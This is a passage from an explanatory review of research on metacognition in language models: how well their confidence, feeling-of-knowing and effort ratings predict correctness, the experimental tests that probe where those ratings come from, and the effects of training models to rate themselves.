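Cao and colleagues give a small example, using ratings made before and after solving problems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, confidence after solving had an AUROC of 0.745, and combining it with the earlier feeling of knowing raised this to 0.757. For Gemini 3 Flash, the better single rating had an AUROC of 0.818 and the combination 0.834. With 100 problems per model, both gains could be due to chance.

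### Changing the cue and changing correctness

All the tests so far rely on correlations, which depend on the questions in the sample. A more direct approach, used in the font-size experiments, is to change a suspected cue without changing actual performance. Researchers could rewrite mathematics problems in unfamiliar notation and keep those that the model still solves just as often. If its effort ratings rise anyway, they depend on a cue that isn't valid for those problems. In the closest existing test, repeating statements raised two models' truth ratings without making the statements any truer.

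The reverse test is to change how often the model is correct and see whether its rating changes too. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, trained seven models on new facts and asked them before and after whether they could answer questions correctly. Training raised all seven models' accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, but the AUROC of their judgments fell in six. The largest drop was in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose accuracy rose from 39 to 51 percent while its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.52.

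The models had learned to give the answers but not to report that they could. Their judgments may have depended on how familiar the topic seemed, which a few added facts would hardly change. Training on short factual answers may also have damaged their ability to answer yes-or-no questions of any kind. Asking them unrelated yes-or-no questions before and after the training would help distinguish between these explanations.

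In Akimitsu's test with economics problems, an irrelevant passage made models less accurate but lowered their difficulty ratings, so those ratings also failed as a cue to accuracy. Neither experiment measured effort, and both dealt more with judgments about the question than with judgments about a finished attempt.

Conversation can also change how valid a rating is. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence at first barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.56, while the probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of about 0.85. After a user tried to persuade the model, the AUROC rose to 0.73 for stated confidence and fell to 0.63 for token probability. Researchers who had measured only one of them would have concluded that persuasion improved or worsened the model's self-assessment, depending on which they chose.

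### Intervening on the model's internal state

A rating could pass many of these tests even if the model worked it out afterwards from the text. Researchers can check for this by changing the model's internal state while keeping the question and answer the same. Kumaran and colleagues lowered a model's stated confidence this way.

Fu and colleagues used a related method, causal tracing, to study judgments of knowing. They corrupted the model's input at the words that named a question's subject, then restored the original internal state one layer at a time. The judgment recovered most when they restored layers about two-thirds of the way through the model. Earlier research had located stored facts roughly a third of the way through. This suggests that the judgment forms after the model recalls the fact. It doesn't show that the judgment is accurate, because a biased judgment would also form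 in some part of the model.

For effort, researchers would first need to find an internal direction that corresponds to high or low ratings. They could subtract the model's average state on low-effort attempts from its average state on high-effort attempts at the same questions, provided the ratings vary enough between attempts. If the two groups contained different questions, the result could be a direction for difficulty instead. Adding the effort direction to the model's state should then change its effort rating but not, for example, its estimate of how long the question is. To show that the direction carries a valid cue, researchers would also have to check that, without any intervention, the model's state along it differs between right and wrong attempts.

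### People rating the same items

*Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, a column from the Association for Psychological Science, describes people and models as broadly alike because both are overconfident and the confidence of both is modestly related to being right. Their confidence could fit that description even if it came from very different processes. A few studies have had people and models rate their confidence on the same tasks, but no one has done this for effort or pleasantness.

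The main result to explain is that confidence predicts correctness better than effort does in people, but often worse than effort does in models. To test whether this difference is real, researchers should compare people and models that answer the same questions, use the same scales and get a similar share right. They should then measure how well each rating predicts correctness, separately for each person and model within each task. If effort still predicts better than confidence in models and worse in people, the difference can't come from the questions or from pooling results across individuals or tasks.

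### What training does to the tests

Developers can train a model to give better ratings, which makes the results harder to interpret. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence. They prepared the training examples in four steps:

1. They sampled several answers to each question and found the most common one.
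2. They calculated the share of samples that agreed with it.
3. They converted that share into the success rate that usually went with it. For example, if answers with 80 percent agreement were right 60 percent of the time, the target was near 60 percent.
4. They trained the model to give the most common answer along with the target, to which they had added a little random variation.

On new grade-school mathematics problems, the AUROC of GPT-4.1 mini's confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.76, and its calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04. The model's accuracy hardly changed.

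The researchers also trained the model on a different task, choosing which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. The table gives the AUROC of its numerical confidence on subjects left out of training.

| Test questions | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained to do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
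| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training to rate carried over to new subjects, though the gain in law was not statistically reliable. Training to compare did not improve the ratings. Training to rate also did not improve comparisons, with one exception in medicine.

If the model used a single sense of how sure it was for both tasks, better access to that sense should help with both. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. The evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because training on one task can also fail to transfer when the model hasn't learned the other task's response format. Training on both tasks gave the best ratings. It also improved GPT-4.1 mini's comparisons, but not Llama's.

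The training signal resembles Koriat's account of human confidence, in which people feel surer when more of their considerations agree, but the underlying process may be different. Every question had one agreement score, so the model was never trained to rate a good attempt at a question differently from a bad one. It could have learned to predict the scores from the kind of question alone. The classifier that saw only the words of a question did much the same for factual questions in the Qwen models. Running the trained models through the same-question test would show whether they learned anything more.

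Fu and colleagues trained their models' judgments directly on whether the answers were correct. When they did this after training the models on new facts, all seven models ended with a higher AUROC than they had started with. They point out that such training neither reproduces nor validates the process behind the human feeling. A rating trained on correctness can be an excellent predictor, as a credit score is, without resembling a feeling.

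Training a model on its own record of right and wrong answers makes some of the tests less informative about where its ratings come from. After such training, the ratings should distinguish right answers from wrong ones and add information beyond ordinary confidence. The model might even predict itself better than an untrained observer could, so a fair comparison would give the observer the same record. Tests that compare attempts at one question, change correctness or alter the model's internal state remain useful, because a model can't pass them just by learning which questions are hard.

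Developers don't usually reveal whether they have trained a released model on self-ratings, so researchers can't assume that its ratings are spontaneous. Comparing the model with earlier versions would help, if they are available. Later updates can undo what training achieved, as happened with the models that learned new facts, so researchers should test the ratings again whenever the model changes.
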